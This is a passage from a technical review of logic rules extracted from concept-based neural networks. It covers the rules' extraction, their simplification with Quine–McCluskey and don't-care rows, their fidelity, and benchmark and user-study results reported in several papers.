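A more serious concern is that the procedure measures accuracy against the true classes, not the network's answers. PyTorch Explain's *Get logic explanations from the neural model*, a page of the library's documentation, lists separate validation samples and their target labels among the inputs, and those labels are the true classes. If the network wrongly assigns every bird on some row to the species, the row's minterm accurately describes the network, but adding it lowers the formula's accuracy, so the procedure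 leaves it out. Someone who reads the rule to find the network's mistakes would miss this one. Selecting terms by fidelity would avoid the problem.

The library has two extraction functions, one for a single class and one for all classes. PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs* lists quite different defaults for them:

| setting | `explain_class` | `explain_classes` |
|---|---|---|
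| most terms to combine | 3 | 1,000 |
| try every combination of those terms | yes | no |
| most concepts per term | none set | 1,000 |
| simplify the terms for single samples | no | no |
| cut-off for concepts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cut-off for the output | 0 | 0 |

The documentation says the second setting tries all "conjunctions" of the top terms, but it presumably means disjunctions, since the result is an OR of terms. Three terms can be combined in seven ways. A thousand terms would allow 2^1000 − 1 combinations, which explains why the setting is off in `explain_classes`.

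The cap of three terms matters when a class has more than three kinds of member. A rule for "even digit" with one term per digit needs five terms, so `explain_class` would leave out two of the digits unless the user raised the cap. Exclusive or needs only two terms. The repository for Logic Explained Networks, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, has an example with 100 samples of four random scores, in which the class is the exclusive or of the first two scores after each is thresholded at 0.5. A μ network prunes the two irrelevant concepts, and extraction with a cap of two terms returns the right formula. The formula scores 100% on test samples, compared with 99% for the network. It can beat the network because it applies the thresholds exactly, while the network only approximates them.

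The output cut-off of 0 suits a network whose last layer gives an unbounded number, as in the exclusive-or example in PyPI's *torch explain*, because a sigmoid would turn 0 into 0.5. The network's outputs for the six birds are already between 0 and 1, so a cut-off of 0 would make all of them positive, and the rule for the species would come out as ¬a ∨ ¬b.

### IF, ONLY IF and IFF rules

Ciravegna and colleagues use the training loss to set the direction of the implication between class and formula. In the table below, y is the true label (1 or 0) and f is the network's output. The last two columns give the loss on sample 5, where f = 0.3, first if the bird belongs to the species (y = 1) and then if it doesn't (y = 0).

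| name | rule | loss per sample | loss if y = 1 | loss if y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | class → formula | max(0, y − f) | 0.70 | 0 |
| ONLY IF | formula → class | max(0, f − y) | 0 | 0.30 |
| IFF | class ↔ formula | −y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f) | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The IF loss penalises only missed members, so it pushes towards a formula that every member satisfies. The ONLY IF loss penalises only false alarms, so it pushes towards a formula that guarantees membership. The IFF loss is the usual cross-entropy and penalises both. (Ciravegna and colleagues print it without the minus signs. Minimising that version would drive the outputs away from the labels.)

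The names are confusing, so the arrows are a safer guide. In ordinary English, "it is a finch only if it has a beak" means that every finch has a beak, which is the rule they call IF.

Each one-way loss has a trivial solution. A network that always outputs 1 has an IF loss of zero, and one that always outputs 0 has an ONLY IF loss of zero. Ciravegna and colleagues say training needs another condition to rule out constant outputs, such as fixing the network's biases or removing them. Their experiments focus on IFF rules.

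The loss connects the network to the labels, but the rule also needs a connection between the network and the formula. Extraction works the same way for all three types of rule. A formula that includes every positive row is true whenever the network's output is positive, at least on the data used for extraction. An IF rule needs this. An ONLY IF rule needs the converse, which fails on rows with conflicting outputs. Sample 5, for example, satisfies the formula but has a negative output. Leaving out rare terms can remove false alarms, but some positive samples then no longer satisfy the formula, which damages an IF rule. So whether to drop a rare or mixed row should depend on the type of rule the user wants.

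All three rules also cover inputs unlike any in the data. Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge that training can enforce the match only on sampled points and that they assume it holds elsewhere. Trying to shorten a formula shows how much depends on that assumption.

### Shortening a formula with Quine–McCluskey

An OR of minterms is usually longer than it needs to be. The Quine–McCluskey method, from the 1950s, shortens it using the identity (x ∧ p) ∨ (¬x ∧ p) = p, which also reduced the earlier formula with "person" and "nose" to "nose". The method applies this identity in every possible way, then picks the terms it needs. *A Scalable Synthesis Algorithm for Reversible Functions* (2025), a paper on circuit design, gives the key definitions. The steps are as follows.

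1. Write each positive row as a string of 1s and 0s, and group the strings by their number of 1s.
2. Compare strings from neighbouring groups. When two differ in exactly one place, write a new string with a dash there, and mark both old ones. For example, 11 and 01 merge into –1.
3. Repeat with the new strings, merging only those whose dashes are in the same places, until no more merge. The strings left unmarked are the prime implicants, the terms that can't lose another literal without becoming true on a negative row.
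4. Make a table with the prime implicants down the side and the positive rows across the top, and mark which covers which. If only one prime implicant covers some row, it is essential and goes into the formula.
5. Cover the remaining rows with as few further prime implicants as possible.

The formula for the six birds has the rows 10 and 01. They differ in two places, so they don't merge. Both are essential prime implicants, so the exclusive-or formula keeps its four literals.

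Step 5 can be difficult. Take three concepts and a class that is positive when they are not all alike. Six of the eight rows are positive, and merging produces six prime implicants, each covering two rows. None is essential, because every row has two that cover it. The shortest formulas use three terms, and there are two of them:

(a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (c ∧ ¬a) and (¬a ∧ b) ∨ (¬b ∧ c) ∨ (¬c ∧ a).

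The two formulas are equivalent, so the software can return either one without changing the answers. The choice may still matter to a reader, who will take "a without b" as a sign of the class from one formula and "b without a" from the other.

A shortcut can also miss both three-term formulas. In Soegeng and colleagues' version of the method, the last stage deletes redundant terms one at a time, the most complex first. If this stage started with all six prime implicants and deleted a ∧ ¬b and then ¬a ∧ b, it would stop at four terms because none of them is redundant, even though three terms are enough to express the function.

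Exact minimisation takes exponential time and memory in the worst case, and *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that some decision trees trigger this case. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) therefore uses Espresso, a standard program that usually finds a compact formula but doesn't guarantee the shortest one.

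### Don't-care rows

So far the simplified formula has been equivalent to the original. It can be much shorter if the simplifier may also choose the output for rows that never occurred in the data, which circuit designers call don't-care rows. Quine–McCluskey includes these rows in the merging step, where they help remove literals, but leaves them out of the covering table because the formula doesn't have to be true on them.

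In the bird example, the don't-care row is 11. It merges with 10 to give 1–, which is the term a, and with 01 to give –1, which is the term b. Neither term merges further.

| prime implicant | covers a ∧ ¬b | covers ¬a ∧ b |
|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no |
| b | no | yes |

Both are essential, so the formula is now a ∨ b. It has two literals instead of four and still matches five of the six outputs. The only change is that crested birds with red wings now count as members of the species.

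The data don't support either value for the missing row. The longer formula, an OR of minterms, makes the row false by a fixed convention, because it is false on every row it doesn't list. The simplifier assigns whichever value gives a formula with fewer literals. The reader sees only the finished rule, so both versions look equally well founded.

Some simplification has this effect without any mention of don't-care rows. Barbiero and colleagues' rule for non-recovery has one term with a single literal and another with two. Minterms from one table all have the same length, so something must have shortened at least one of them. PyTorch Explain's older documentation describes an option to simplify a formula only if the simplified version is 100% accurate. This accuracy is measured on data, so the check can't detect a literal that matters only for combinations missing from the data. For example,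 shortening ¬a ∧ b to b leaves the answers for all six birds unchanged, because none of them has both features.

Soegeng and colleagues measured how much don't-care rows shorten the formulas. They extracted formulas from all the non-trivial truth-table nodes in their TT-Sparse models, across 28 datasets with five runs each, and treated input combinations absent from the training data as don't-care rows. The table gives the average number of literals per node.

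| inputs per node | literals without don't-care rows | literals with them | saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 12% |
| 3 | 3.02 | 2.25 | 25% |
| 4 | 5.57 | 3.40 | 39% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 5.06 | 52% |
| 6 | 19.24 | 7.13 | 63% |

The saving grows with the number of inputs because a larger table has more rows that don't appear in a given dataset. In these models, the outputs of those missing rows are known, since the extraction procedure computes every row's output before setting some aside. The 12 literals saved at six inputs were needed only to describe the node on combinations absent from the training data. Soegeng and colleagues call their rules exact, but their narrower claim, that this step preserves exact fidelity on the observed training distribution, is the accurate one. A node and its rule may disagree on a new patient with an unusual combination of symptoms.

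They also suggest that the simplification acts as regularisation, so a simpler rule may generalise better. This is possible, since the network's answer on a combination it never trained on may be wrong. But that would be a reason to prefer the formula as a classifier, not as a description of the network.

Work on hardware gives some idea of how often the missing rows matter. *ReducedLUT* (2024) compresses networks made of lookup tables. It marks an entry as a don't-care if the training data never use it, so accuracy on the training data can't change. For new data, the paper relies on earlier work in which arbitrary values for unobserved entries didn't significantly reduce test accuracy. Test sets usually come from the same source as the training data and seldom contain the missing combinations, so this result is reassuring only for data like the training data.

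### Even and odd digits

The digit experiment of Barbiero and colleagues, in which an image classifier supplies the ten digits as concepts, takes this to an extreme. The extracted rule for "even" is an OR of five minterms, each with one even digit plain and the other nine digits negated:

(zero ∧ ¬one ∧ ¬two ∧ … ∧ ¬nine) ∨ (two ∧ ¬zero ∧ ¬one ∧ … ∧ ¬nine) ∨ …

Each minterm has ten literals, so the formula has length 50 in all five runs. Quine–McCluskey can't shorten it while keeping it equivalent, because any two minterms differ in two places (for example, zero is true in one and two is true in the other) and so can't be merged.

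Now treat the missing rows as don't-cares. If exactly one digit is true for every image, the data contain ten of the 1,024 possible rows, and the other 1,014 are free. Merging then yields 16 prime implicants. Ten of them are pairs such as one ∧ three, which no single digit satisfies, so they are useless here. The remaining six are the five single literals "zero", "two", "four", "six" and "eight", and the term ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine. None is essential, because every even digit satisfies both its own literal and the long term. There are two ways to cover the five even digits without waste:

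- zero ∨ two ∨ four ∨ six ∨ eight
- ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine

Each of these formulas has five literals, the fewest possible for a formula that fits the data. They give the same answer for all ten digits but agree on only 62 of the 1,024 rows in the full table. The table below compares them with the original formula and with the version that Barbiero and colleagues call the logically correct ground truth, which joins the five even digits with exclusive or (⊕). The last three columns show the answers when the classifier finds no digit, both a four and a nine, or both a zero and a six.

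| formula for "even" | literals | rows on which it is true | no digit | four and nine | zero and six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| five minterms | 50 | 5 | false | false | false |
| zero ∨ two ∨ four ∨ six ∨ eight | 5 | 992 | false | true | true |
| ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine | 5 | 32 | true | false | true |
| zero ⊕ two ⊕ four ⊕ six ⊕ eight | not a DNF | 512 | false | true | false |

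Barbiero and colleagues write that only their method produces a rule that matches the ground truth. Their rule does match it on the ten rows that appear in the data, but so do both short formulas. On the other rows, the extracted rule often differs from the supposed ground truth.

The data don't favour either five-literal formula. A program that minimises the number of terms will return the negated formula, which has only one, while a program that minimises the number of literals must break the tie arbitrarily. But the formulas describe the network differently. The unnegated formula suggests that the network detects signs of an even digit. The negated one suggests that it detects signs of an odd digit and answers "even" when there are none, including for a blank page. A simplified rule therefore supports conclusions about combinations that occurred in the data, but its form, including which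 concepts appear and whether they are negated, may be a by-product of the simplifier.

How much this matters depends on whether the missing rows are impossible or merely unobserved. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) contains both cases. In its tables of rules read off an attention network, every row that doesn't appear in the data is a don't-care, so terms may extend into it. In another kind of table, the only don't-cares are bit patterns that don't encode anything. For example, if three states are stored in two bits, one of the four patterns is unused, and a simplifier can safely give it any output.

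The labels allow only the ten rows in the table, since each digit has exactly one label, but the rule takes thresholded scores from a classifier, which can produce other rows. If the ten scores come from a softmax, they add up to 1, so at most one can exceed 0.5. The possible rows are then those ten and the row with no digit, which occurs when the probability is spread over several digits and no score exceeds 0.5. The two short formulas disagree on that row. If each score comes from its own sigmoid, all 1,024 rows are possible.

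If the goal is to describe the network, the missing rows are often easy to fill in, because f can be run on any concept scores. Running it on (1, 1) would show what it does with a crested bird with red wings, and 1,014 extra runs would cover the missing digit rows. These runs would not show whether the network's answers are right. Each run also tests only one point in its row. The network might accept (1, 1) and reject (0.6, 0.6), just as it accepted sample 1 and rejected sample 5.

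## How good the extracted formulas are when concepts are labelled

Most published results on the quality of extracted formulas come from two 2021 papers, the entropy-network study by Barbiero and colleagues and the paper on Logic Explained Networks by Ciravegna and colleagues. Both test on unseen samples from the same four datasets. They report model accuracy (the share of samples the network classifies correctly) and the formula's accuracy, fidelity and length. They also report consistency, which is how often the same concepts recur in the formulas when the model learns from different parts of the data.

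Barbiero and colleagues measure formula accuracy by computing an F1 score for each class's formula and averaging the scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of samples satisfying the formula that belong to the class) and recall (the share of samples in the class that satisfy the formula).

In their main text, Barbiero and colleagues define length as the number of "terms" in the DNF, but in their appendix they define it as the number of terms in each minterm. They report a length of 50 for the even-digit rule, which has five minterms of ten literals each. This fits only the first definition, and only if "terms" means literals. The worked example for their library on PyPI is consistent with this reading, since it lists a complexity of 4 for exclusive or, the number of literals it contains.

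### The tasks and the rivals

| dataset | content | concepts | classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | records of 32,536 intensive-care patients | 90 | recovers or dies |
| V-Dem | political indicators for 202 countries, 1789–2020 | 82 | electoral democracy or not |
| MNIST | images of handwritten digits | 10 | even or odd |
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of birds | 108 | 200 species |

For MIMIC-II, the concepts come directly from the patient's record, with continuous measurements divided into categories such as "age high". For V-Dem, one network predicts the 82 indices from 483 finer indicators, and the formulas describe a second network that classifies regimes from those indices. For the two image datasets, a small convolutional network (ResNet10) produces the concept scores.

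Barbiero and colleagues compared the entropy network with decision trees, ψ networks and Bayesian rule lists. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. A Bayesian rule list is an ordered chain of if-then-else rules. The algorithm that builds it finds frequent combinations of features, then uses Bayesian statistics to choose and order a few of them.

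Ciravegna and colleagues compared their μ and ReLU networks with the same rival methods. The table combines results from the two papers. Each cell gives model accuracy, then formula accuracy, in per cent.

| method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entropy network | 79.1 / 66.9 | 94.5 / 89.9 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 93.0 / 95.2 |
| μ network | 80.0 / 71.8 | 90.4 / 88.2 | 99.8 / 99.7 | 92.2 / 93.7 |
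| ReLU network | 80.1 / 70.3 | 92.1 / 90.2 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 92.3 / 88.0 |
| ψ network | 77.2 / 49.5 | 89.8 / 67.1 | 99.8 / 65.6 | 91.9 / 76.1 |
| decision tree | 77.5 / 69.2 | 85.6 / 85.5 | 99.8 / 99.7 | 81.6 / 89.4 |
| Bayesian rule list | 76.4 / 70.6 | 91.2 / 91.2 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 90.8 / 96.0 |

As a classifier, the entropy network is never more than 0.2 points behind an ordinary neural network, which scored 77.8%, 94.5%, 99.7% and 93.1% on the four tasks. But its formulas are less accurate than those of Bayesian rule lists on all four tasks, and less accurate than even the decision tree's on MIMIC-II.

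The two numbers in each cell are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. A decision tree and its rules give the same answers, yet the tree scores 77.5 and its rules 69.2 on MIMIC-II, while on CUB the tree scores 81.6 and its rules 89.4. The choice of measure alone can therefore produce a gap of about eight points in either direction. It probably accounts for most of the entropy network's 12-point drop on MIMIC-II, and the network's apparent gain on CUB doesn't show that the formulas classify birds better than the network does.

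The next table gives length in literals, with consistency in brackets.

| method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entropy network | 3.5 (29%) | 3.1 (46%) | 50.0 (100%) | 3.7 (36%) |
| μ network | 15.8 (71%) | 9.1 (42%) | 80.5 (100%) | 14.7 (77%) |
| ReLU network | 39.5 (54%) | 18.4 (65%) | 73.3 (100%) | 60.6 (44%) |
| ψ network | 20.6 (28%) | 5.4 (38%) | 96.9 (96%) | 16.0 (41%) |
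| decision tree | 66.6 (40%) | 30.2 (72%) | 47.5 (42%) | 45.9 (21%) |
| Bayesian rule list | 57.7 (30%) | 145.7 (73%) | 1,352.3 (100%) | 8.9 (43%) |

The entropy network's clearest advantage is that its formulas are short. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that they are always "non-dominated", meaning that no rival's formulas are both shorter and more accurate. On the three tasks where the network's formulas are the shortest, this claim is weak because it would hold however inaccurate they were. On MNIST, their own figures contradict it, since the decision tree's rules are both shorter (47.5 literals against 50) and slightly more accurate (99.74% against 99.62%).

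### How even the contest was

Barbiero and colleagues limited decision trees to a height of 5 on the three two-class tasks and 30 on CUB to keep their rules about as long as the other methods', but the tree's rules for MIMIC-II were still 19 times as long as the entropy network's. The limit may also have lowered the trees' accuracy. On V-Dem, the tree scored 85.6%, while a random forest, which averages many trees, scored 93.1% on the same concepts. Testing a range of heights would show how much of the tree's lower accuracy comes from the limit.

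Barbiero and colleagues also tuned the methods unequally. They searched for entropy-network settings that maximised both model accuracy and formula accuracy on validation data, but left the Bayesian rule lists at their default settings because the lists took too long to train.

Converting everything to DNF further disadvantages the competing methods. In a rule list, the third rule applies only if the first two didn't. The order of the list conveys this, but a DNF must include the negations of all earlier rules, and negating an AND gives an OR, which multiplies the terms. This accounts for much of the 1,352 literals on MNIST. For trees, Barbiero and colleagues print part of a MIMIC-II rule whose first two terms differ only in the last of five tests, whether the value for intravenous fluids on day one is normal. The two terms merge into one with four literals instead of ten, so the printed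 rule is not in its shortest form. The entropy network's rules, however, had been simplified to some extent.

A literal in a tree's rule can also be harder to interpret than one in a network's formula, because trees set their own cut-offs. One printed rule for even digits requires the score for "nine" to be below 0.0000197. Calling that "not a nine" would hide that the tree is using tiny differences in a score that is practically zero.

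The error margins don't help to decide close cases. Both papers report the decision tree's accuracy on MIMIC-II as 77.53 ± 1.45, but Barbiero and colleagues describe the margin as a standard error over five folds, while Ciravegna and colleagues describe it as a standard deviation over ten. At least one description must be wrong. Over five folds, a standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so it's unclear how seriously to take the entropy network's 1.5-point lead over the tree.

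V-Dem is an easier test than it looks because the class labels come from the project's high-level democracy indices, which its researchers build partly from the mid-level indices used as concepts. One of the μ network's rules for "electoral democracy" requires freedom of expression, freedom of association, fair elections, elected officials and the rule of law. The first four are components of V-Dem's electoral democracy index, so the rule largely recovers how the label was made. Data from successive years in one country are also very similar, so if the folds split the rows at random, many test rows had near-copies in the training data.

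### Fidelity

The table gives the fidelity of each network's formulas in per cent. Trees and rule lists have a fidelity of 100% by construction.

| network | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entropy | 79.1 | 90.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| μ | 88.4 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 95.2 |
| ReLU | 75.6 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 89.3 |
| ψ | 51.6 | 69.7 | 65.7 | 77.3 |

Barbiero and colleagues describe their approach as very close to a white box, with MIMIC-II as the only exception. That exception is important because, if fidelity there means simple agreement, a doctor who reads the rule would mispredict the network's output for about one patient in five. Even 79% fidelity may overstate how well the rule matches the network. A rule that always answered "recovers" would agree with the network as often as the network predicts recovery, and the paper doesn't report how often that is.

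The same problem is more serious on CUB. Each formula there predicts whether a photograph shows a particular species, and on average only one photograph in 200 does. A formula that is always false therefore agrees with 99.5% of the labels, and with nearly as many of the network's predictions. The reported fidelity of 99.86% is hard to judge without knowing how it was calculated, and both papers define fidelity only as a match with the network's predictions. The *Logic explanation metrics* page of PyTorch Explain's documentation lists functions for complexity, consistency and formula accuracy, but none for fidelity.

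The published numbers are conflicting evidence about how fidelity was calculated. The entropy network misclassifies about 7% of the photographs, and each mistake makes at most two of the 200 yes/no answers wrong, so at most about 0.07% of all answers are wrong. Formulas with an average F1 of 95% are wrong on roughly another 0.05% to 0.1%. The formulas and the network must therefore agree on about 99.8% or more of the answers, which fits the reported fidelity. If fidelity is this simple agreement rate, it adds almost nothing to the two accuracy figures.

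The ψ network's 77.3%, however, is easier to explain as an F1 score against the network's predictions than as simple agreement. If it were simple agreement, the formulas would have given the wrong answer 45 times as often as an always-false formula. With an average F1 of 76%, that is possible only if the formulas for roughly a quarter of the species were useless, either true of nearly every bird or scored as zero, and the rest were almost perfect.

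Formula accuracy is the safer figure for CUB because its F1 score of 95.2% rules out trivial formulas. A formula that is always false would have an F1 of 0 for its species, or about 50% when averaged with the F1 for "all other birds".

### Do the same rules come back?

PyTorch Explain describes consistency as the average frequency of concepts in a list of formulas. If the average covers only concepts that occur in at least one of the five folds' formulas, it can't fall below 20%. The entropy network's 29% on MIMIC-II is close to this minimum and means that the average concept appeared in only 1.4 of the five formulas. A hospital that retrained the network on a slightly different set of patients would probably get a rule about different conditions. The μ network's formulas on this dataset were more than four times as long but much more consistent, at 71%.

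Barbiero and colleagues say their method closely follows Bayesian rule lists on consistency. Averaged over the four tasks, consistency is 53% for the entropy network, 62% for rule lists and 51% for ψ networks. The entropy network's average depends heavily on its 100% for MNIST, where every formula includes all ten digits.

A high score wouldn't guarantee stable rules either, because the measure counts only which concepts appear. For example, two of the rules that Ciravegna and colleagues selected for display come from μ networks and predict death in intensive care. One requires a stroke, high age and no atrial fibrillation, while the other requires a stroke, atrial fibrillation and two other conditions. The measure would count atrial fibrillation as a shared concept, although the rules treat it in opposite ways.

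The second of these rules comes from an experiment in which the networks imitated a black-box model instead of learning from the true outcomes. The results need some caution because, for both decision trees and μ networks, the formula accuracy, length and consistency match those in the original MIMIC-II experiment to two decimal places. That is hard to explain if the models learned from different targets.

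Ciravegna and colleagues also tested clustering without class labels. The networks received twelve concepts, the ten digits plus "even" and "odd", and had to form two groups. The ψ network did best. Its groups matched even and odd digits 99.9% of the time, and in every run its formulas used only the concepts "even" and "odd", with two literals per formula. The μ and ReLU networks reached 95% and 97%, with consistencies of 35% and 45%. Strong pruning therefore seems to suit problems with very short solutions.

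### What the bird concepts measure

The CUB results are weaker evidence than they seem that short formulas can describe a hard visual task. Barbiero and colleagues adopted Koh and colleagues' majority vote within each species, which gives each species one fixed pattern of 108 true/false values. A rule only has to find a few values that distinguish this pattern from 199 others.

The published rules fit this description. For example, the rule for the black-billed cuckoo is "grey legs and brown crown", which does not include the bill. This rule may separate the species from the other 199 in the dataset, but many other birds have grey legs and a brown crown.

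Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined the closely related version with 112 attributes. They found that the species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and on only about 84% when the comparison is limited to the annotators' most confident judgments. Some of the disagreement arises because a bird's legs or tail are out of sight or because males and females differ. The annotations also contain mistakes, since a single crowd worker labelled each photograph.

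Saralajew and colleagues then trained three kinds of classifier on the true annotations of each photograph, without the image. The best reached 37.5% accuracy on the 200 species, while concept bottleneck models commonly report over 70%. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and an image model can pick up gradations that a yes/no label misses. Still, the gap is too large for the annotated concepts alone to explain accuracies above 70%.

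Their explanation is that the concept network g can recognise the species first and derive the attributes from it, so it can get every species-level attribute right without looking at the relevant body part. When they restricted the network to small patches of the image, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, networks trained on species-level labels used the bird's head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail.

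This changes the meaning of a rule without affecting its formula accuracy. A literal such as "black belly" may be true because the network detected a head typical of a black-bellied species. Someone checking the rule against the photograph would look at the belly instead of the head, and the rule could fail on a bird with an unusual combination of features.

The absolute accuracies on CUB also need an explanation. Koh and colleagues' standard network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, but the small ResNet10 that Barbiero and colleagues trained from scratch as a black-box baseline misclassified only 6.9%. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since five-fold cross-validation leaves 80% of the photographs for training, compared with about half in the dataset's standard split. The difference would also arise if g had been trained on the test photographs, and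 Barbiero and colleagues don't say whether they trained g afresh for each fold.

### Using the rules to detect attacks

Ciravegna and colleagues used the bird rules to automatically detect adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They trained one network to predict both the species and the attributes, then attacked its species outputs. If an attack changes the predicted species from gull to cuckoo but the predicted attributes still describe a gull, the prediction violates the cuckoo rule and the system can reject the image.

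Adding the rules raised accuracy under attack considerably. The ReLU network's long rules protected best, although they took more computation. Their length makes them hard to read, but it was an advantage here. However, the attack targeted only the species outputs. An attacker who knew about the rules could also try to change the attributes to match the false species, which would be a much harder test of the defence.

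### How long a rule people can read

Barbiero and colleagues mark a rule length of about nine as the most that laypeople can handle. They cite research on short-term memory, including George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", whose upper end is nine. They also cite a paper by Nelson Cowan with "the magical number 4" in its title. If the limit were four, the entropy network's average rules for patients, regimes and birds would only just meet it. However, these limits concern what people can hold in mind, and someone reading a rule has it in front of them.

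Soegeng and colleagues use a much looser limit of 50, which they attribute to a user study by Lage and colleagues (2019). They write that rule sets above this limit become "functionally unintelligible". The μ network's formulas for birds average 14.7 literals, which is over the first limit but well under the second.

Neither limit reflects how a rule is organised. The rule for even digits has 50 literals, but its pattern is obvious after the first line. A decision tree of height 5 may need 67 literals when written as a DNF, but a reader classifying one patient follows a single path with at most five tests. Counting literals is useful for comparing formulas of the same kind, but much less useful for comparing a formula with a tree or a rule list.

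### Whether concept explanations help people decide

A short rule may still be useless to the person reading it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested directly whether concepts help people, in two studies with 705 participants in total. One group judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. The model used only six concepts, to avoid overloading people. The table gives participants' accuracy for each kind of support.

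| support | emails | sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, participants did better when shown concepts than when given no support. The overall gains over showing the label alone were small and not statistically significant, but the concepts did help people avoid repeating some of the model's mistakes. On emails the model misclassified, participants who saw a fixed display of concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

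Bogani and colleagues see the most promise in letting users correct the concepts. Participants mostly changed the concepts that needed correcting. In the sparrow study, they altered 33% of wrongly detected concepts and 5% of correctly detected ones. About a third of those who could make changes never did. Without these people, the interactive group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out may select for more motivated participants, but point out that the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

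They suggest that concepts help most when people find the task difficult and can easily see whether each concept is present. The standard bird data can fail the second condition, because a bird photographed from behind can still be labelled "striped breast". For their own study, they chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand.

These participants saw six coloured boxes rather than a formula, and the prediction came from a weighted sum of the concepts. The results therefore support showing people a few concepts they can check, but don't establish how much an explicit OR of ANDs would add. A formula that matches the network could make it easier to predict what changing a concept will do, but one with the fidelity reported for MIMIC-II would often mislead.

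## Why the formula and the network disagree

Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, remeasured the fidelity of entropy networks using the data preparation and training procedure of Ciravegna and colleagues. They define fidelity as the F1 score between the formula's answers and the network's. On even and odd digits, their networks were as accurate as those of Barbiero and colleagues (99.8%), but the formulas' fidelity averaged only 41.0%, compared with 99.6% in the original paper. The standard error of 8.2 points over 15 runs implies a standard deviation of about 32 points, so fidelity varied widely between runs.

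Some disagreements come from tabulating the network's behaviour. Others come from the concepts, which can make a formula misleading even when it matches the network perfectly.

### Thresholding discards the size of a score

Ragno and colleagues built a test with cut-offs that they chose themselves. Five features vary evenly between 0 and 1, and a sample is positive when

(x1 > 0.5 ∧ x2 > 0.2) ∨ (x1 > 0.5 ∧ x3 > 0.7).

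With every cut-off at 0.5, the samples (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) share the row (true, false, false) for the first three features, although only the first sample is positive. Most samples are positive in every row where x1 is true, so the best formula at this cut-off is "x1", which is wrong on 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 7% of samples. This fits the results for the ReLU networks, which were 99.1% accurate, while their rules were 93.1% accurate.

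Thresholding alone doesn't explain the entropy networks' results. The networks were 94.7% accurate, but their rules scored 59.5%. The best run produced the rule x1 > 0.5, which should score about 93%, yet the reported spread of 0.6 points is too small to include a run with that score. Thresholding can explain a loss of 7 points here, so the rest must come from the extraction settings or the scoring.

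This kind of error appears as rows for which the network gives both outputs. Counting the less common output in each row and adding up the counts gives the smallest number of disagreements with the network that any formula over those columns can have.

One remedy is to learn the cut-offs. Ragno and colleagues pass each feature x through σ(x·e^w + b), where w and b are trainable. The result exceeds 0.5 exactly when x > −b/e^w, so training moves the cut-off. Their network recovered cut-offs of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70, and its rules reached 95.7% accuracy. But a learned cut-off changes what a literal means. With a cut-off of 0.2, the literal "hooked bill" means only that the score for hooked bill exceeds 0.2, which is a weaker statement than "the bill is hooked".

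Another remedy is to give f only true/false concepts, so that it has one answer per row. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a bottleneck trained on true/false concepts classified 67.3% of the bird photographs correctly, against 67.5% for one with graded scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, the figures were 38.0% and 39.3%. However, the true/false bottlenecks were trained on values drawn at random according to the scores, and a fixed cut-off might reduce accuracy more.

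### Concepts below the mask still count

Suppose an entropy layer gives "black wing" a weight of 1 and "white belly" a weight of 0.4, and the output is positive when the weighted scores add up to more than 0.9. Two birds both score 0.7 for the wing, but the first scores 0.9 for the belly and the second scores 0.1. Their totals are 1.06 and 0.74, so only the first gets a positive output. The mask drops the belly, so the formula gives both birds the same answer.

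This also produces rows with both outputs, but adding the belly column separates them. To measure the effect directly, one can fix every dropped concept at its average, run the network again and count how many outputs change.

The intensive-care data help to isolate this source of error because their features are already true or false, so thresholding them loses nothing. In Ragno and colleagues' measurements, fidelity on this dataset was 71% for the entropy network and 75% for the ReLU network, and in both of these omitted concepts can still affect the output. It was 91% for the μ network, which disconnects them. The μ network's longer formulas may account for part of the difference. (The ψ network also disconnects unused concepts but reached only 58%, presumably because it rounds at every neuron.)

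Disconnecting the dropped concepts and then continuing to train, as in the μ network, removes the error. Lowering the mask's cut-off only reduces the error and makes the formula longer. For the ReLU network, Ciravegna and colleagues warn of a "serious risk" that an explanation for one sample will give little information about the original network or the class as a whole.

### Combinations missing from the data

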